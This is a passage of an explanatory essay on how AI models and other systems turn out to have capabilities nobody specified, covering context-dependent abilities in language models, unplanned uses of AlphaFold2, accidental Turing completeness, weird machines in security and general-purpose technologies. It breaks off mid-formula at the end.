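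A model that keeps notes writes part of its own context. A tester who examines it on the first day tests it with one context, but by the hundredth day the service may be running with a very different one. Epoch AI similarly warned in July that a system able to learn during use could gain dangerous capabilities after release, which would make them harder to identify beforehand.

How the software manages the context can matter as much as what the context contains. Epoch AI found that when the software condensed the record of play earlier, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. On ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. The software developer Simon Willison explains that OpenAI's version kept the model's reasoning between requests so that the model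 could reuse earlier work.

Adding to the context can also take abilities away. In Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench*, when agents with unchanged weights were given more tools, skills or helper agents, they failed at tasks they had previously solved. The largest drop on the benchmark's measure was 34.7%. Gemini 1.5 Flash already had some ability in Guarani, but its score for translating the language into English fell from 41.3 to 38.7 when Aycock and colleagues added a whole grammar book to the prompt. So a deployer can't assume that a service with a longer context can do everything it could do with a shorter one.

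Averages are again easier to predict than particular abilities. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* gives agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 realistic tasks, and their average progress follows an S-shaped curve almost exactly. Agents' learning speed also appears to double about every three months. If this continues, what a service can learn after release will make up more of what it can do.

### Are emergent abilities just in-context learning?

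*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* mentions a common view that emergent abilities are just in-context learning. Some people find this reassuring. Their argument, at its strongest, is that a language model has knowledge, fluency and one general ability to follow the pattern in its prompt, rather than hundreds of undiscovered abilities. On this view, developers know about that general ability and can test it, and the supposed extra abilities are absent without a suitable prompt, so whoever writes the prompt controls them.

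This is partly right. Gemini 1.5 Flash has no hidden ability to translate Kalamang, and searching its weights for one would be a mistake. If most surprising abilities similarly depend on material in the prompt, a model is less likely to suddenly do something dangerous when nothing in its context has shown it how.

But the view doesn't cover every case. Asking a model to think step by step improved its arithmetic with no examples in the prompt, and abilities that developers now train for directly, such as programming, don't depend on them either.

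Even where the view is right, it makes a model's abilities only slightly easier to know, because it replaces a long list of unexplained skills with one explained skill that has no definite limit. It is useful for an employer to know that a new employee learns quickly, but that doesn't tell the employer what the employee will be able to do after reading everything in the office library. The CL-bench results also suggest that this general ability is uneven, since a model may learn regulations from a prompt but fail to learn a new kind of mathematics.

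The view does help a deployer decide what to examine. If an ability comes from the context, the instructions, documents and notes a service can receive matter at least as much as the model's training history. For example, a developer may have kept a dangerous subject out of the training data, but a user could still paste in a textbook on it.

### Specifications that survive

A service can be specified most completely when its context is fixed and its input is restricted. Suppose a phrasebook service has fixed instructions and no text box. The customer picks one of 20 source languages, one of 20 target languages and one of 20 stock phrases, which makes 8,000 combinations. The company can switch off random sampling, run every combination and have translators check the results. It then knows what the service does, whatever else the model might be able to do. If the company adds a text box that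 accepts 20 tokens, the number of possible inputs rises to 10^100.

If the company fixes the context but accepts free text, it can still measure how well the service does on average with ordinary requests. This average is often enough for a customer who wants to know whether the translations are good. It doesn't cover requests that include their own instructions or examples, because these in effect change the context.

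Restricting input length also limits how much a user can teach the model, but the limit would have to be tight. Eight hundred tokens were enough for rough translation of Kalamang, and a useful translation service would have to accept texts at least that long.

Some claims about inability also hold if they include the conditions. Gemini 1.5 Flash could translate Kalamang with some prompts, but it was close to true that it couldn't when its context contained no Kalamang, and a deployer who controlled the context could rely on that. A service that keeps notes between sessions loses this advantage. If the phrasebook company let its model keep notes on past customers, its 8,000 checked translations would be reliable only until the model wrote the first note.

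## Do narrow specialist models also turn out to do more than they were built for?

Yes, though the extra abilities people have found are mostly close to the original task. DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 only to predict the shapes of proteins, whereas TranslateGemma began as a general model. AlphaFold2 outputs positions for atoms, so no input could make it write a program. But soon after its release in 2021, biologists found several uses for it that DeepMind had not trained it for.

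A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that usually folds into a specific three-dimensional shape. *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence* (Lawrence, El-Shazly et al., 2024) distinguishes folding, the physical process, from structure, the resulting shape. AlphaFold2 predicts the structure without simulating the folding. It receives the sequence of one chain and a multiple sequence alignment, a set of related sequences lined up position by position. Residues that touch tend to change together as the protein evolves, a pattern called coevolution, so positions that vary together in the alignment are probably close in space.

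AlphaFold2 did its specified job extremely well. Its median accuracy in the 2020 round of the field's main competition was 92.4 out of 100, according to *ColabFold* (Mirdita, Schütze and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a faster and free way to run the model.

### Predicting two proteins at once

Many proteins work in complexes with other proteins, but the first version of AlphaFold2 had no option for predicting complexes. Yoshitaka Moriwaki, one of ColabFold's developers, announced on Twitter that it could predict them anyway if the user joined the two sequences with a long linker. Shortly afterwards, Minkyung Baek tweeted a better method, which leaves out the linker and adds a large number to the second protein's position numbers. This method already worked in a similar model, RoseTTAFold.

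The trick works because of how AlphaFold2 represents the distance between two residues along the chain. For residues number i and j, it uses

relative position = j − i, limited to the range from −32 to 32.

The model therefore gets the same position information about any two residues that are 32 or more places apart. Suppose one protein has 100 residues and the other has 80. If the user joins them directly, residue 100 of the first protein and residue 101, the start of the second, are numbered as neighbours in one chain. If the user numbers the second protein from 301 to 380 instead, every pair of residues across the gap is at least 201 places apart, which is beyond the limit. Without any change to its weights, the model then gets the same position information about the two proteins as it gets about distant parts of a single long chain, and it learned in training to work out how such parts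 fit together.

Gao, An and colleagues (2022), in *AF2Complex predicts direct physical interactions in multimeric proteins with deep learning*, measured how well this works. They used 17 pairs of proteins whose structures became public after AlphaFold2's training data ended. The predictions were acceptable or better for 15 pairs, and of medium or high quality for 13. On DockQ, which scores from 0 to 1 how well a predicted complex matches the real one, the methods averaged as follows:

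| Method | Mean DockQ score |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold2's separate predictions, fitted together by a docking program | 0.25 |
| A more elaborate combination of docking and AlphaFold2 | 0.47 |
| The numbering trick, with the original AlphaFold2 weights | 0.62 |
| AlphaFold-Multimer, which DeepMind later trained on complexes | 0.65 |

With only 17 pairs, the gap between the last two rows means little. Mirdita and colleagues ran their own test on 17 complexes and found that AlphaFold-Multimer was the most accurate overall, but that the trick did better on some. So users had got most of the benefit of a purpose-built model from one that was never trained on complexes.

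The same set-up could also help identify which proteins bind to each other. Gao and colleagues ran all 561 possible pairs of the 34 proteins in their test and looked for the 17 pairs that actually bind. With a strict cutoff, they found about 45% of those pairs, and about 90% of the pairs they picked were correct.

The trick does not always work. In both cases where it failed for Gao and colleagues, one of the proteins had fewer than ten sequences in its alignment. *Elucidation of protein function using computational docking and hotspot analysis* reports that AlphaFold2 also could not predict how an enzyme that breaks down antibiotics binds to a protein that blocks it. A docking program could, when given AlphaFold2's structure for each protein.

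Researchers still used the trick in 2025, after AlphaFold3 became available. *gapTrick* (Chojnowski, 2025) combined it with a rough starting arrangement of the proteins and was tested on 3,978 complexes. Among the weakly bound ones, AlphaFold3 predicted 62% correctly and gapTrick 82%. But Chojnowski made the starting arrangements by taking the correct structures, turning each chain up to 30 degrees and moving it slightly. The improvement would probably be smaller for a biologist starting from only a guess.

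Users also made AlphaFold2 more accurate at its original task. The model normally feeds its prediction back through the network three times, which its developers call recycling. When Mirdita and colleagues raised this to 12, average accuracy on the competition proteins rose from about 0.89 to 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, mainly because predictions improved for proteins with few known relatives. This elicitation gap is small compared with those of language models, but it shows that specialist models can have one too.

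### New uses for the confidence score

AlphaFold2 gives each residue a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, that estimates how accurate the prediction is around that residue. Some stretches of protein are disordered, meaning they have no fixed shape. A low score may mean the model has failed or that there is no single shape to predict, so biologists began to use low scores to look for disorder. *Predicting multiple conformations via sequence clustering and AlphaFold2* (Wayment-Steele, Ojoawo and colleagues, 2023) cites growing evidence that low scores correlate with disorder measured in laboratories.

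High confidence scores are less reliable evidence that a protein is ordered. The review *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (Lee and Porter, 2026) mentions work in which AlphaFold2 confidently predicted well-folded structures for some disordered proteins with repetitive sequences.

AlphaFold2's confidence scores also turned out to be useful for assessing structures made by other programs. In 2022, Roney and Ovchinnikov introduced AF2Rank, which gives AlphaFold2 a candidate structure and uses the model's output to score how plausible it is. AF2Rank picked out structures that agreed with experiment for 283 proteins. This suggested that AlphaFold2 had learned something like an energy function, which rates how stable a shape is. If so, it might be able to assess shapes unlike any in its training data.

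Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, gave AlphaFold2 a harder test, choosing between two real shapes of the same protein, one more stable than the other. It chose the more stable one half the time, no better than chance. AlphaFold2 can evidently tell good structures from bad ones in many cases, but this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that it has learned protein energy in general.

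### Can it find a protein's second shape?

An estimated 0.5% to 5% of proteins switch between two quite different folds. One is KaiB, part of the daily clock of some bacteria. It mostly has one shape by day and takes another at night, when it binds to a partner. DeepMind designed AlphaFold2 to predict one structure per sequence. For KaiB, it predicted the night shape, although the day shape is more stable for the KaiB tested.

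Wayment-Steele and colleagues noticed that AlphaFold2 predicted the day shape when they gave it only the 50 sequences most similar to KaiB's. With 100, it predicted the night shape again. They suspected that different relatives carried evidence for different shapes, and that evidence from the larger group masked evidence from the smaller one. Their method, AF-Cluster, groups the related sequences by similarity and runs AlphaFold2 on each group separately. It predicted both shapes of KaiB and of two other proteins, RfaH and MAD2. It failed on three more, whose second shape occurs only when several copies of the protein join together.

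The team also tested predictions in the laboratory. AF-Cluster predicted that a little-studied variant of KaiB would favour the night shape, and measurements of the protein confirmed it. The team then used the predictions to choose three mutations that should make another KaiB favour the night shape, and the share of its molecules in that shape rose from 11% to 86%. So the method can produce correct new information about real proteins. But the night shape was already known, so these experiments don't show whether AlphaFold2 could predict a shape absent from its training data.

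Lauren Porter's group at the US National Institutes of Health has since argued that it mostly cannot. Schafer, Chakravarty and colleagues (2024), in *Sequence clustering confounds AlphaFold2*, reported that random samples of the related sequences worked better than clusters, and that AF-Cluster mistook some single-fold relatives of KaiB for fold switchers. Schafer, Lee and colleagues (2025) published the critique in *Nature*. The original team had also tried random samples of KaiB's relatives, but only 1 of 500 small samples came close to the day shape.

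Chakravarty and colleagues then ran a much larger test, with more than 280,000 predictions for 92 fold-switching proteins. AlphaFold's training data probably included both shapes of nearly all these proteins.

| Method | Proteins with both shapes predicted (of 92) |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold2, standard settings | 11 |
| AlphaFold-Multimer | 12 |
| AlphaFold3, with binding partners where possible | 7 |
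| SPEACH_AF, which hides parts of the alignment | 7 |
| AF-Cluster | 18 |
| All methods together | 32 |

AF-Cluster did best, but it missed four fifths of the proteins. Its users would also have trouble picking out the correct predictions. About 30% of all its structures, and nearly 70% of those with the highest confidence, matched neither known shape.

For seven proteins outside the training data, another 280,000 or so predictions produced only one success. The drop from 32 in 92 is weaker evidence than it seems, because five of the seven were relatives of a single protein, RfaH, and nobody has shown that another, BCCIPα, switches folds at all. Chakravarty and colleagues also mention that a newer method, AFsample2, found the missing shape of one of the others.

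### Learned ability or recall?

AlphaFold2 might find thousands of second shapes that nobody has seen if it infers them from coevolution, but users can expect only shapes that resemble known ones if it recalls them from training. A correct answer is consistent with either explanation, so researchers have tried several ways to distinguish the two.

One test is to remove the evidence that the model would need to infer a structure. Chakravarty and colleagues gave AlphaFold2 only the sequence of RfaH's end section, with no recycling and no related sequences from which to use coevolution. All 25 predictions were bundles of helices, the shape this section has inside the complete resting protein. In the laboratory, the section forms a beta sheet on its own. They concluded that the model had probably memorised the helical structure.

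A later result weakens that conclusion. In *Structure prediction of alternative protein conformations*, Bryant and Noé retrained the AlphaFold2 architecture on data that left out proteins' alternative shapes. Lee and Porter report that this model, CFold, also predicts a bundle of helices from the same single sequence, although its training data did not include the helical form of RfaH. They take this as evidence that the prediction does not require coevolution, which seems right, but it also means the prediction does not require a memory of that structure. Something in the sequence itself may lead both models to predict helices.

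Retraining is a cleaner test, and its results are mixed. CFold predicted 57% of the alternative shapes left out of its training, so the architecture can do more than recall. Its successes were small or moderate changes, such as two parts of a protein moving relative to each other, and it systematically failed on fold switches. When Lee and Porter gave it the 12 sequence clusters that had worked best for RfaH and MAD2 in AlphaFold2, none of the 1,200 resulting structures agreed with experiment. CFold had less training data than AlphaFold2, so it may have failed because it is a weaker model. But it correctly predicted one shape each of RfaH and MAD2 from full alignments, which makes that explanation less likely.

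Wayment-Steele and colleagues defended their account by scrambling the columns of those 12 clusters, which should destroy the links between positions while keeping the mix of amino acids at each one. AlphaFold2 then found the right shapes less often, so the links seem to matter. The original paper also reported that MSA Transformer found signs of both KaiB shapes in the clusters. That model trains only on sequences, so it can't have been recalling a structure. Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Sequence Purification for Accurate Prediction of Multiple Conformational States with AlphaFold2*, also attribute their success with second shapes to coevolution, but their method runs on AlphaFold2, so they can't rule out help from its training data.

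Lee and Porter reply that the scrambling test does not address the key question of whether AlphaFold2 must have already learned a shape to predict it from a cluster. The two sides' results are compatible if coevolution in a cluster helps AlphaFold2 choose among folds it has already learned but is not enough to predict a very different one. That seems the best reading of the evidence so far, although most of the tests against AF-Cluster come from one group.

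AlphaFold2 can also do something between recall and inference. It normally predicts one of two folds for an engineered protein called Sa1 V90T. When researchers paired the protein's sequence with that of a single relative that has the other fold, the model predicted that fold instead. It connected a new sequence with a familiar shape, without having memorised that answer for that protein. Porter's group uses this tendency in a method called CF-random, which they say predicts fold switchers more reliably than earlier AlphaFold-based methods.

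*SF-Cluster* (2026) describes another way of choosing related sequences, tested with about 17,000 AlphaFold2 runs on proteins that include KaiB, RfaH and MAD2. Another 2026 paper, *Generating Dynamic Structures Through Physics‐Based Sampling of Predicted Inter‐Residue Geometries*, compares a physics-based method with AF-Cluster, AFsample2 and CFold. It scores each method by whichever of its structures is closest to a known shape, and AF-Cluster produced up to 566 structures for one protein. The score therefore measures whether the right shape is among the structures a method produces. A biologist who doesn't know the right shape would still have to pick it out, and the confidence score is a poor guide.

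### Confident mistakes

AlphaFold models can also produce structures that are physically almost impossible. In *Topological links in predicted protein complex structures reveal limitations of AlphaFold*, Hou, Xie and colleagues (2023) found complexes in which two protein chains were interlocked like links in a metal chain. Folded proteins would have to unfold to link this way. They checked 90,500 predictions and found these links in 1.72% of them. Choosing only the most confident prediction for each pair of proteins only reduced the rate to 1.44%. After they removed errors in the data, the rate in 22,003 high-quality experimental structures was about 0.08%.

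These predictions came from AlphaFold-Multimer, so the numbering trick did not cause the failure. DeepMind had trained this model specifically for complexes, but its predictions still did not reflect a fact that any biologist would take for granted. This is probably because the model learned what finished complexes look like, and that task did not require working out how the chains got there.

Mistakes occur with single chains too. Chakravarty, Lee and Porter (2024), in *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction*, discuss two forms of a human protein, BCCIPα and BCCIPβ, whose sequences are about 80% identical but whose shapes are completely different. AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3 predict BCCIPβ correctly but predict the same shape for BCCIPα. The structure of BCCIPα became public only in 2023, and the training data contained nothing much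 like it.

The models can also be too sensitive. In a case study of COVID-19 proteins, *On the Robustness of AlphaFold* (2023) reports that changing five residues could make AlphaFold predict a very different structure with about the same confidence. Both kinds of mistake occur in the task AlphaFold2 was built for, so a narrow model can have limits its developer did not specify, even on its intended task.

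### How far from the trained task?

*Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution*, a review, says that AlphaFold's uses have spread far beyond single shapes of single natural proteins. That is true from a biologist's point of view, but all the new uses still concern the shapes of proteins, so from outside the field they look similar to the original one. Drexler claims that a narrow system's scope is fuzzy but bounded, and these uses fit that claim much better than the discoveries in general language models do.

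There were reasons to expect the success with complexes. Gao and colleagues point out that the physical forces that hold the parts of one protein together also hold separate proteins together. Many proteins that form complexes in bacteria are also fused into a single chain in more complex organisms. A model that had learned how the parts of a long chain fit together had therefore learned most of what it needed for complexes.

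This argument is easier to make after seeing the result, though. Predicting a protein's second fold also seems close to predicting its first, yet AlphaFold2 is bad at it. Predicting the effect of a single mutation seems close to its task too, but Wayment-Steele and colleagues note that AlphaFold2 had not managed this with its default settings. Knowing a model's task lets a user rule out distant abilities such as programming, but it helps much less in deciding which nearby abilities the model has.

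Some other specialist models did turn out to be useful for judging mutations. A protein language model learns to fill in hidden amino acids in natural sequences. Researchers found that they could use one to estimate the effect of a mutation without training it on any measurements of mutations. They compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two residues at that position:

score = log P(new residue) − log P(original residue).

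If the model gives the original residue a probability of 0.5 and the new one 0.005, the new one is 100 times less likely, and the mutation is more likely to be harmful. This use is also close to the training task, because evolution tends to remove harmful mutations from the sequences the model trains on.

An ability can be dangerous even if a model needs it for its intended task. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues described an experiment with a drug-design model that normally searched for promising molecules and penalized those likely to be toxic. The researchers reversed the toxicity penalty, and the model proposed large numbers of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. The researchers did not make any of the molecules. The developers had deliberately built in toxicity prediction, so an accurate list of the model's capabilities would have included it, but someone reading the list would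 still have had to think of the misuse.

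## How does ordinary software come to do things nobody designed?

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but they often don't know everything it can do. Parts that each work as designed can combine to do something nobody planned. A fault can also put a program into a state its author never considered, where its normal instructions have new effects.

### Turing completeness

A Turing machine is an imaginary computer described by the mathematician Alan Turing. It has a tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. A finite table of rules determines what it does. One rule might be "in state A, on reading a 1, write a 0, move left and go to state B". Computer scientists generally accept that such machines can carry out any calculation that has a step-by-step procedure.

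A system is Turing-complete if it can simulate every Turing machine. To prove this, it is enough to show that the system can simulate one universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other from a description on its tape. The system needs memory, a way to act differently depending on what is in the memory (branching) and a way to repeat steps indefinitely (looping). No physical computer strictly qualifies, because its memory is finite. When people call a real system Turing-complete, they usually mean that it would be if its memory could grow without limit.

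Gwern's catalogue *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* lists systems that, unlike programming languages, are Turing-complete by accident. They include PowerPoint animations, the SVG image format and CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. In PowerPoint, a person has to keep clicking the only active button, but makes no decisions. Gwern thinks it is difficult to write a useful system that isn't Turing-complete.

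Turing completeness limits what anyone can know about a system in advance. Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to almost any question about what a program computes. People can still prove things about particular programs, but no tool can answer such questions for every program a Turing-complete system could run.

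### A computer with one instruction

The processors in most personal computers have an instruction called mov, which copies a value from one place to another. It has no built-in way to compare two values or choose between them. Dolan (2013) showed in *mov is Turing-complete* that a program made only of mov instructions, plus one jump back to the start, can simulate any Turing machine.

Dolan's program uses the computer's memory as the tape. It arranges the memory in pairs of numbers, one standing for a symbol and the other giving the address of the next pair. To branch, the program first checks whether two addresses are the same. It writes 0 at the first address and 1 at the second, then reads the first. If it finds a 1, the addresses are the same, because the second write replaced the first. The program then puts two possible values side by side in memory and uses the 0 or 1 to pick one.

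On each pass, the program tests one rule of the Turing machine. If the rule doesn't apply, the same instructions still run but leave the tape unchanged. The jump then starts the next pass. To halt, the program reads from an invalid address, which crashes it.

This gives users no new ability, since the processor already has instructions for comparing and branching. It is also extremely slow. In *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* (2020), a Hacker News discussion of Gwern's catalogue, a commenter quotes a figure of about seven hours per frame for a version of the game Doom that uses only mov.

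### A card game that computes

Magic: The Gathering is a card game with more than 20,000 cards, each with text that states its effect. Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019), in *Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete*, built a universal Turing machine with 2 states and 18 symbols inside a two-player game. It works as follows:

- Creatures serve as memory. A creature's type stands for a symbol, its colour shows whether the cell is to the left or right of the head, and its toughness shows how far away it is. The creature at the head has a toughness of 2, its neighbours have 3, and so on.
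- Branching comes from 36 cards, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each creates a new creature when one of a particular type dies. Players can edit these types with other cards, so that one card creates a white Sliver whenever an Aetherborn dies. This means "on reading symbol 1, write symbol 18 and move left".
- For looping, one card forces the first player, Alice, to play the only card in her hand, and another returns it to the bottom of her deck. The same four cards therefore keep coming round.

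To read a cell, Alice plays a card that lowers every creature's toughness by 2. Only the creature at the head dies, and its death triggers the matching rule. Further cards then shift the other creatures along the tape.

If the machine halts, Alice wins, and if it runs forever, the game is a draw. Neither player has any choices left, yet no general procedure can work out the result of every such game. Churchill published a version in 2012 that worked only if players always chose to use optional effects. The 2019 version uses only compulsory effects, and a player could set it up with a tournament-legal 60-card deck.

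*Magic: the Gathering is as Hard as Arithmetic* (2020) adapts the machine so that Alice can feed it one number per turn. *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) adds another card game to the list.

The designers of Magic wrote down what every card does, but they did not learn from these descriptions that the cards could form a computer. This is a problem for Drexler's hope that people could understand a complex system by testing its components separately. Testing ordinary games would not have helped much either, because players would almost never arrange the cards into a computer by accident.

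### Computing anything is not the same as doing anything

Gwern warns that accidental Turing completeness can be a way out of a small, predictable system into one that "could do anything". Several people in the Hacker News discussion objected that Turing completeness only means a system can compute anything. Computing does not by itself let a program write to a disk, use the internet or start another program. One commenter gave the example of the text editor Notepad++, in which a user can run a program by pressing "Replace all" repeatedly. This changes the text but gives the user no power over the rest of the computer. Web browsers run strangers' programs written in JavaScript, a Turing-complete language, and mostly confine them successfully.

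Another commenter replied that many programs already have access to the internet and to private data, whether or not they need it, and that an attacker who can run hidden code inside one of them may need nothing more. This is a fair warning about badly confined software, but the danger comes from the program's permissions and from faults that let the attacker use them, so the objection seems right. Turing completeness makes a system's behaviour harder to predict, but how much harm an unexpected result can do depends on what else the system can access.

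Thomas Dullien, a security researcher, takes a similar view in a 2018 blog post, *Our misuse of "Turing completeness" and "weird machine" is harmful and confusing*. He argues that whether an attacker can exploit a system depends mostly on which states the attacker can get it into, and much less on what the system can compute.

### Weird machines

Security researchers first used the term "weird machine" in a 2009 talk, according to *What are Weird Machines?*, a web page on the history of the idea. Dullien (2017) defined the term precisely in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*.

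He starts from the machine that the developer wants, which he calls the intended finite-state machine. It has a finite set of states and rules for which state each input leads to. It has no bugs by definition, because it is whatever the developer meant. But the developer has only a general-purpose processor, and so writes a program that makes the processor imitate the intended machine. The processor can then be in three kinds of state:

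- A sane state represents a state of the intended machine.
- A transitory state occurs partway through an intended step and always leads to a sane state, whatever input arrives.
- A weird state is any other state.

A programming mistake, a hardware fault or a damaged file can put the processor into a weird state. The program usually can't detect this, so it keeps applying its normal steps to data its author never meant them to handle. This usually produces another weird state. Whoever supplies the input is then in effect programming a new machine, with each input acting as an instruction.

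This new machine is called a weird machine. Nobody designed its instructions, which depend on the original program and on the first weird state that program entered. An exploit is a program that runs on a weird machine and breaks one of the intended machine's security rules.

Predicting which states a weird machine can reach is very hard. Dullien says that more complex software tends to give attackers more options, and that even experts often misjudge whether a fault is exploitable. For example, many people thought random hardware errors that change single bits of memory were impossible to exploit until researchers did it.

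### Two programs for the same job

Dullien's main example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs, each made up of a password and a secret. Both are 32-bit numbers. Anyone who sends the right password receives the secret, and the server deletes the pair. The security rule is that an attacker should do no better than guessing:

P(attacker obtains the secret) ≤ n / 2³²,

where n is the number of inputs the attacker sends. A million inputs would give a chance of at most about 1 in 4,300.

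Dullien wrote two programs for this server. One keeps the pairs side by side in an array and searches it from the beginning each time. The other uses linked lists, in which each pair is stored with a third number, the address of the next pair. The two programs do the same job, so ordinary tests of their answers would not distinguish them. Similarly, D'Amour and colleagues' models had equal scores but behaved differently under stress.

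He then imagined an attacker who can pause the program only once, change any one bit of memory outside the processor's registers (a few cells it uses for current work), and let the program continue.

That is enough to defeat the linked-list version. If an address is wrong, the program reads from the wrong place and may treat one kind of number as another. Dullien shows that the attacker can use this to obtain the secret, even though the program runs its instructions only in orders its author allowed.

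The array version has no stored addresses to corrupt, so a changed bit can affect only a password or a secret. Dullien's proof covers each possible result:

- The array may still hold a valid set of pairs. If the attacker knew the password, ordinary requests could have produced the same set. If not, the change does not help.
- Two pairs may end up with the same password. This is a weird state, but an attacker who can't change bits could obtain all the same outputs in other ways.
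- A pair may lose its secret, leaving a zero. The server can then give a strange answer, but the answer reveals nothing.

An ordinary attacker with at most 10,000 extra inputs could therefore gain anything that the attacker with the changed bit could. Those inputs would fill up to 4,999 earlier places in the array with dummy pairs and then empty them. By the security rule, they would add at most 10,000/2³², or about 1 in 430,000, to the chance of success.

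The array is probably so robust partly because nearly anything it could contain is a valid set of pairs, which leaves few weird states to reach. A list of addresses can go wrong in many more ways.

This safety makes the server less efficient, because it may have to search 5,000 places for each request. The proof covers only one kind of attacker, and someone who could change two bits might still succeed. But it shows that a developer can sometimes prove what a program will not do, even after a fault, if the program is small and the developer states the proof's conditions.

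Dullien (2016), in *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks*, distinguishes making a program that a given attacker can't exploit from the more familiar goal of proving a program correct. A program can have one property without the other. A correct program never enters a weird state because of its inputs alone, while a program the attacker can't exploit may enter weird states, as long as none of them lead to a result that breaks the security rules.

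### Accept the simplest input that will do

Developers can also try to stop attackers from using inputs to put a program into a weird state. *What are Weird Machines?* explains that language-theoretic security, or LangSec, aims to eliminate broad classes of input-related bugs. Its supporters treat a program's valid inputs as a language with a grammar. They advise developers to write down the simplest grammar that will do the job and check each input against it before the rest of the program acts on that input.

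The complexity of the grammar determines how hard this check is. A date in the form 2026-12-05 follows a fixed pattern of ten characters, so a small finite-state machine can check it by reading them in order. To check nested brackets, a program must also keep track of which brackets are still open. Developers can generate reliable checkers for both automatically. If an input can contain any program, no checker can decide in every case whether running it would be safe. There is then also no general method to guarantee that two pieces of software will interpret every message the same way.

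A simple language does not solve every problem. Dhall, a language for configuring software, guarantees that every program will eventually finish, but a commenter on Hacker News points out that a short Dhall program can take longer than the sun will last. Checking inputs would not have protected Dullien's linked-list server either, because the attacker's inputs were all valid and the fault was in the memory. LangSec's advice is still good, since many real faults start with a malformed input.

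### Are language models Turing-complete?

A language model with a limited context is not Turing-complete by itself. Schuurmans (2023) points out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that such a model is equivalent to a finite-state machine if it always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Schuurmans then added an external memory to Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, without changing its weights.

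A simple program fetches a prompt from external memory and sends it to the model. It then searches the answer for values to store and for the name of the next prompt, and repeats. The memory holds the tape, the program provides the loop, and the model does the branching. To imitate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and 2 symbols, the model must answer only 29 different prompts correctly, because two of the 30 combinations of state and symbol share a prompt. Schuurmans tried all 29, and the model got every one right.

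The test can be complete only because the system never sends the model any other kind of prompt. Although the system could in theory compute anything, not every model that Schuurmans tried succeeded in running it. Flan-U-PaLM did, but it could not reliably follow "if … then … else" instructions, which are among the most common constructions in programming, so Schuurmans had to write them without the "else".

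Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) did not use the external memory in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. They used an unusual way of generating text, in which the model adds its output to the end of a growing string and works its way along that string. With one fixed set of instructions, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules needed to imitate the same universal machine.

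Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved a more general theorem about prompting. They designed a single transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that can compute any computable function φ if it receives the right prompt π:

answer(π, x) = φ(x) for every input x.

The prompt depends on the function but not on the input. It is a program in a simple language whose instructions move along one of two tapes, write a 0 or 1, or jump to another instruction depending on the current symbol. The transformer writes out each step in its chain of thought, which serves as its memory, and reads the steps back to work out what is on the tapes. Earlier research had shown that without a chain of thought, a transformer can't determine whether the number of ones in an input of arbitrary length is odd or even.

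The theorem shows that fixed weights need not limit a model to a fixed list of functions. But Qiu and colleagues worked out their transformer's weights by hand and did not show that training on text would produce anything similar. They also assumed exact arithmetic and unlimited space for the chain of thought. The models that Schuurmans and colleagues used were trained in the ordinary way, but the results cover only prompts in one rigid format.

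Trained models also make mistakes, and these add up over a long program, as they do under all-or-nothing scoring. If a model got each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete 10,000 steps correctly only about once in 22,000 attempts.

These theorems also give little idea of what a model can do for someone who doesn't already have a program for the task. To make Qiu and colleagues' transformer translate Greek, the user would have to put a complete translation program in the prompt. An office computer with no translation software could also translate Greek if someone gave it such a program, but nobody would list translation among its abilities. In-context learning is useful because a few examples are often enough, and these theorems do not explain why they are.

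### Why a prompted model is not a weird machine

In Dullien's sense, a weird machine works outside the intended states, after something has gone wrong. A chatbot that unexpectedly writes web pages isn't a weird machine, because prompting a model uses its intended interface. When Shameem got GPT-3 to write web pages, he gave it text and it predicted the next tokens, as OpenAI intended.

In his 2018 post, Dullien complains that people call surprising computation a "weird machine" even when they are using the system as designed. By his definition, the computer made of Magic cards isn't a weird machine either, because every card does what its text says. Capabilities discovered in language models are more like this case than an exploit, since people find new results by combining things the system already does.

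The difference affects what a developer can do about an unwanted ability. A developer who finds a weird machine can look for and repair the fault that let the program leave its intended states. A general model that writes a web page has no such fault, because its developer intended it to continue a user's text. A company that offers the model only for translation has to enforce that narrower purpose with its own limits on what the service accepts and does.

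## Do other general-purpose technologies reveal their uses only after release?

Inventors have often had little idea how people would use their inventions. The steam engine began in the eighteenth century as a pump for flooded mines, and according to the economist Rosenberg's *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, people long thought of it only as a pump. It later drove textile factories, railways and ships. Economists class it as a general-purpose technology, along with electricity and the computer, and their theory helps explain why the makers of such technologies are bad at predicting their uses. If general AI models belong to the same class, the discovery of new capabilities after training may seem less strange.

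### Why users do the discovering

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the theory in a 1995 article. They define a general-purpose technology as one that people use across much of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts complementary inventions in the sectors that adopt it. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), David and Wright quote their remark that most such technologies open up opportunities "rather than offering complete, final solutions".

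Because a general-purpose technology needs complementary inventions, its users discover many of its uses. The maker of an electric motor sells a way to turn a shaft, but a baker or printer has to find out what that could do in their business, which they know far better than the maker does.

A made-up example shows how the maker's work and the users' work feed each other. Suppose that z is the quality of a new technology and t is the amount of inventive work a hospital does to fit it to its own needs. The hospital gains zt, and the work costs it t²/2, so its net gain is

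zt − t²/2,

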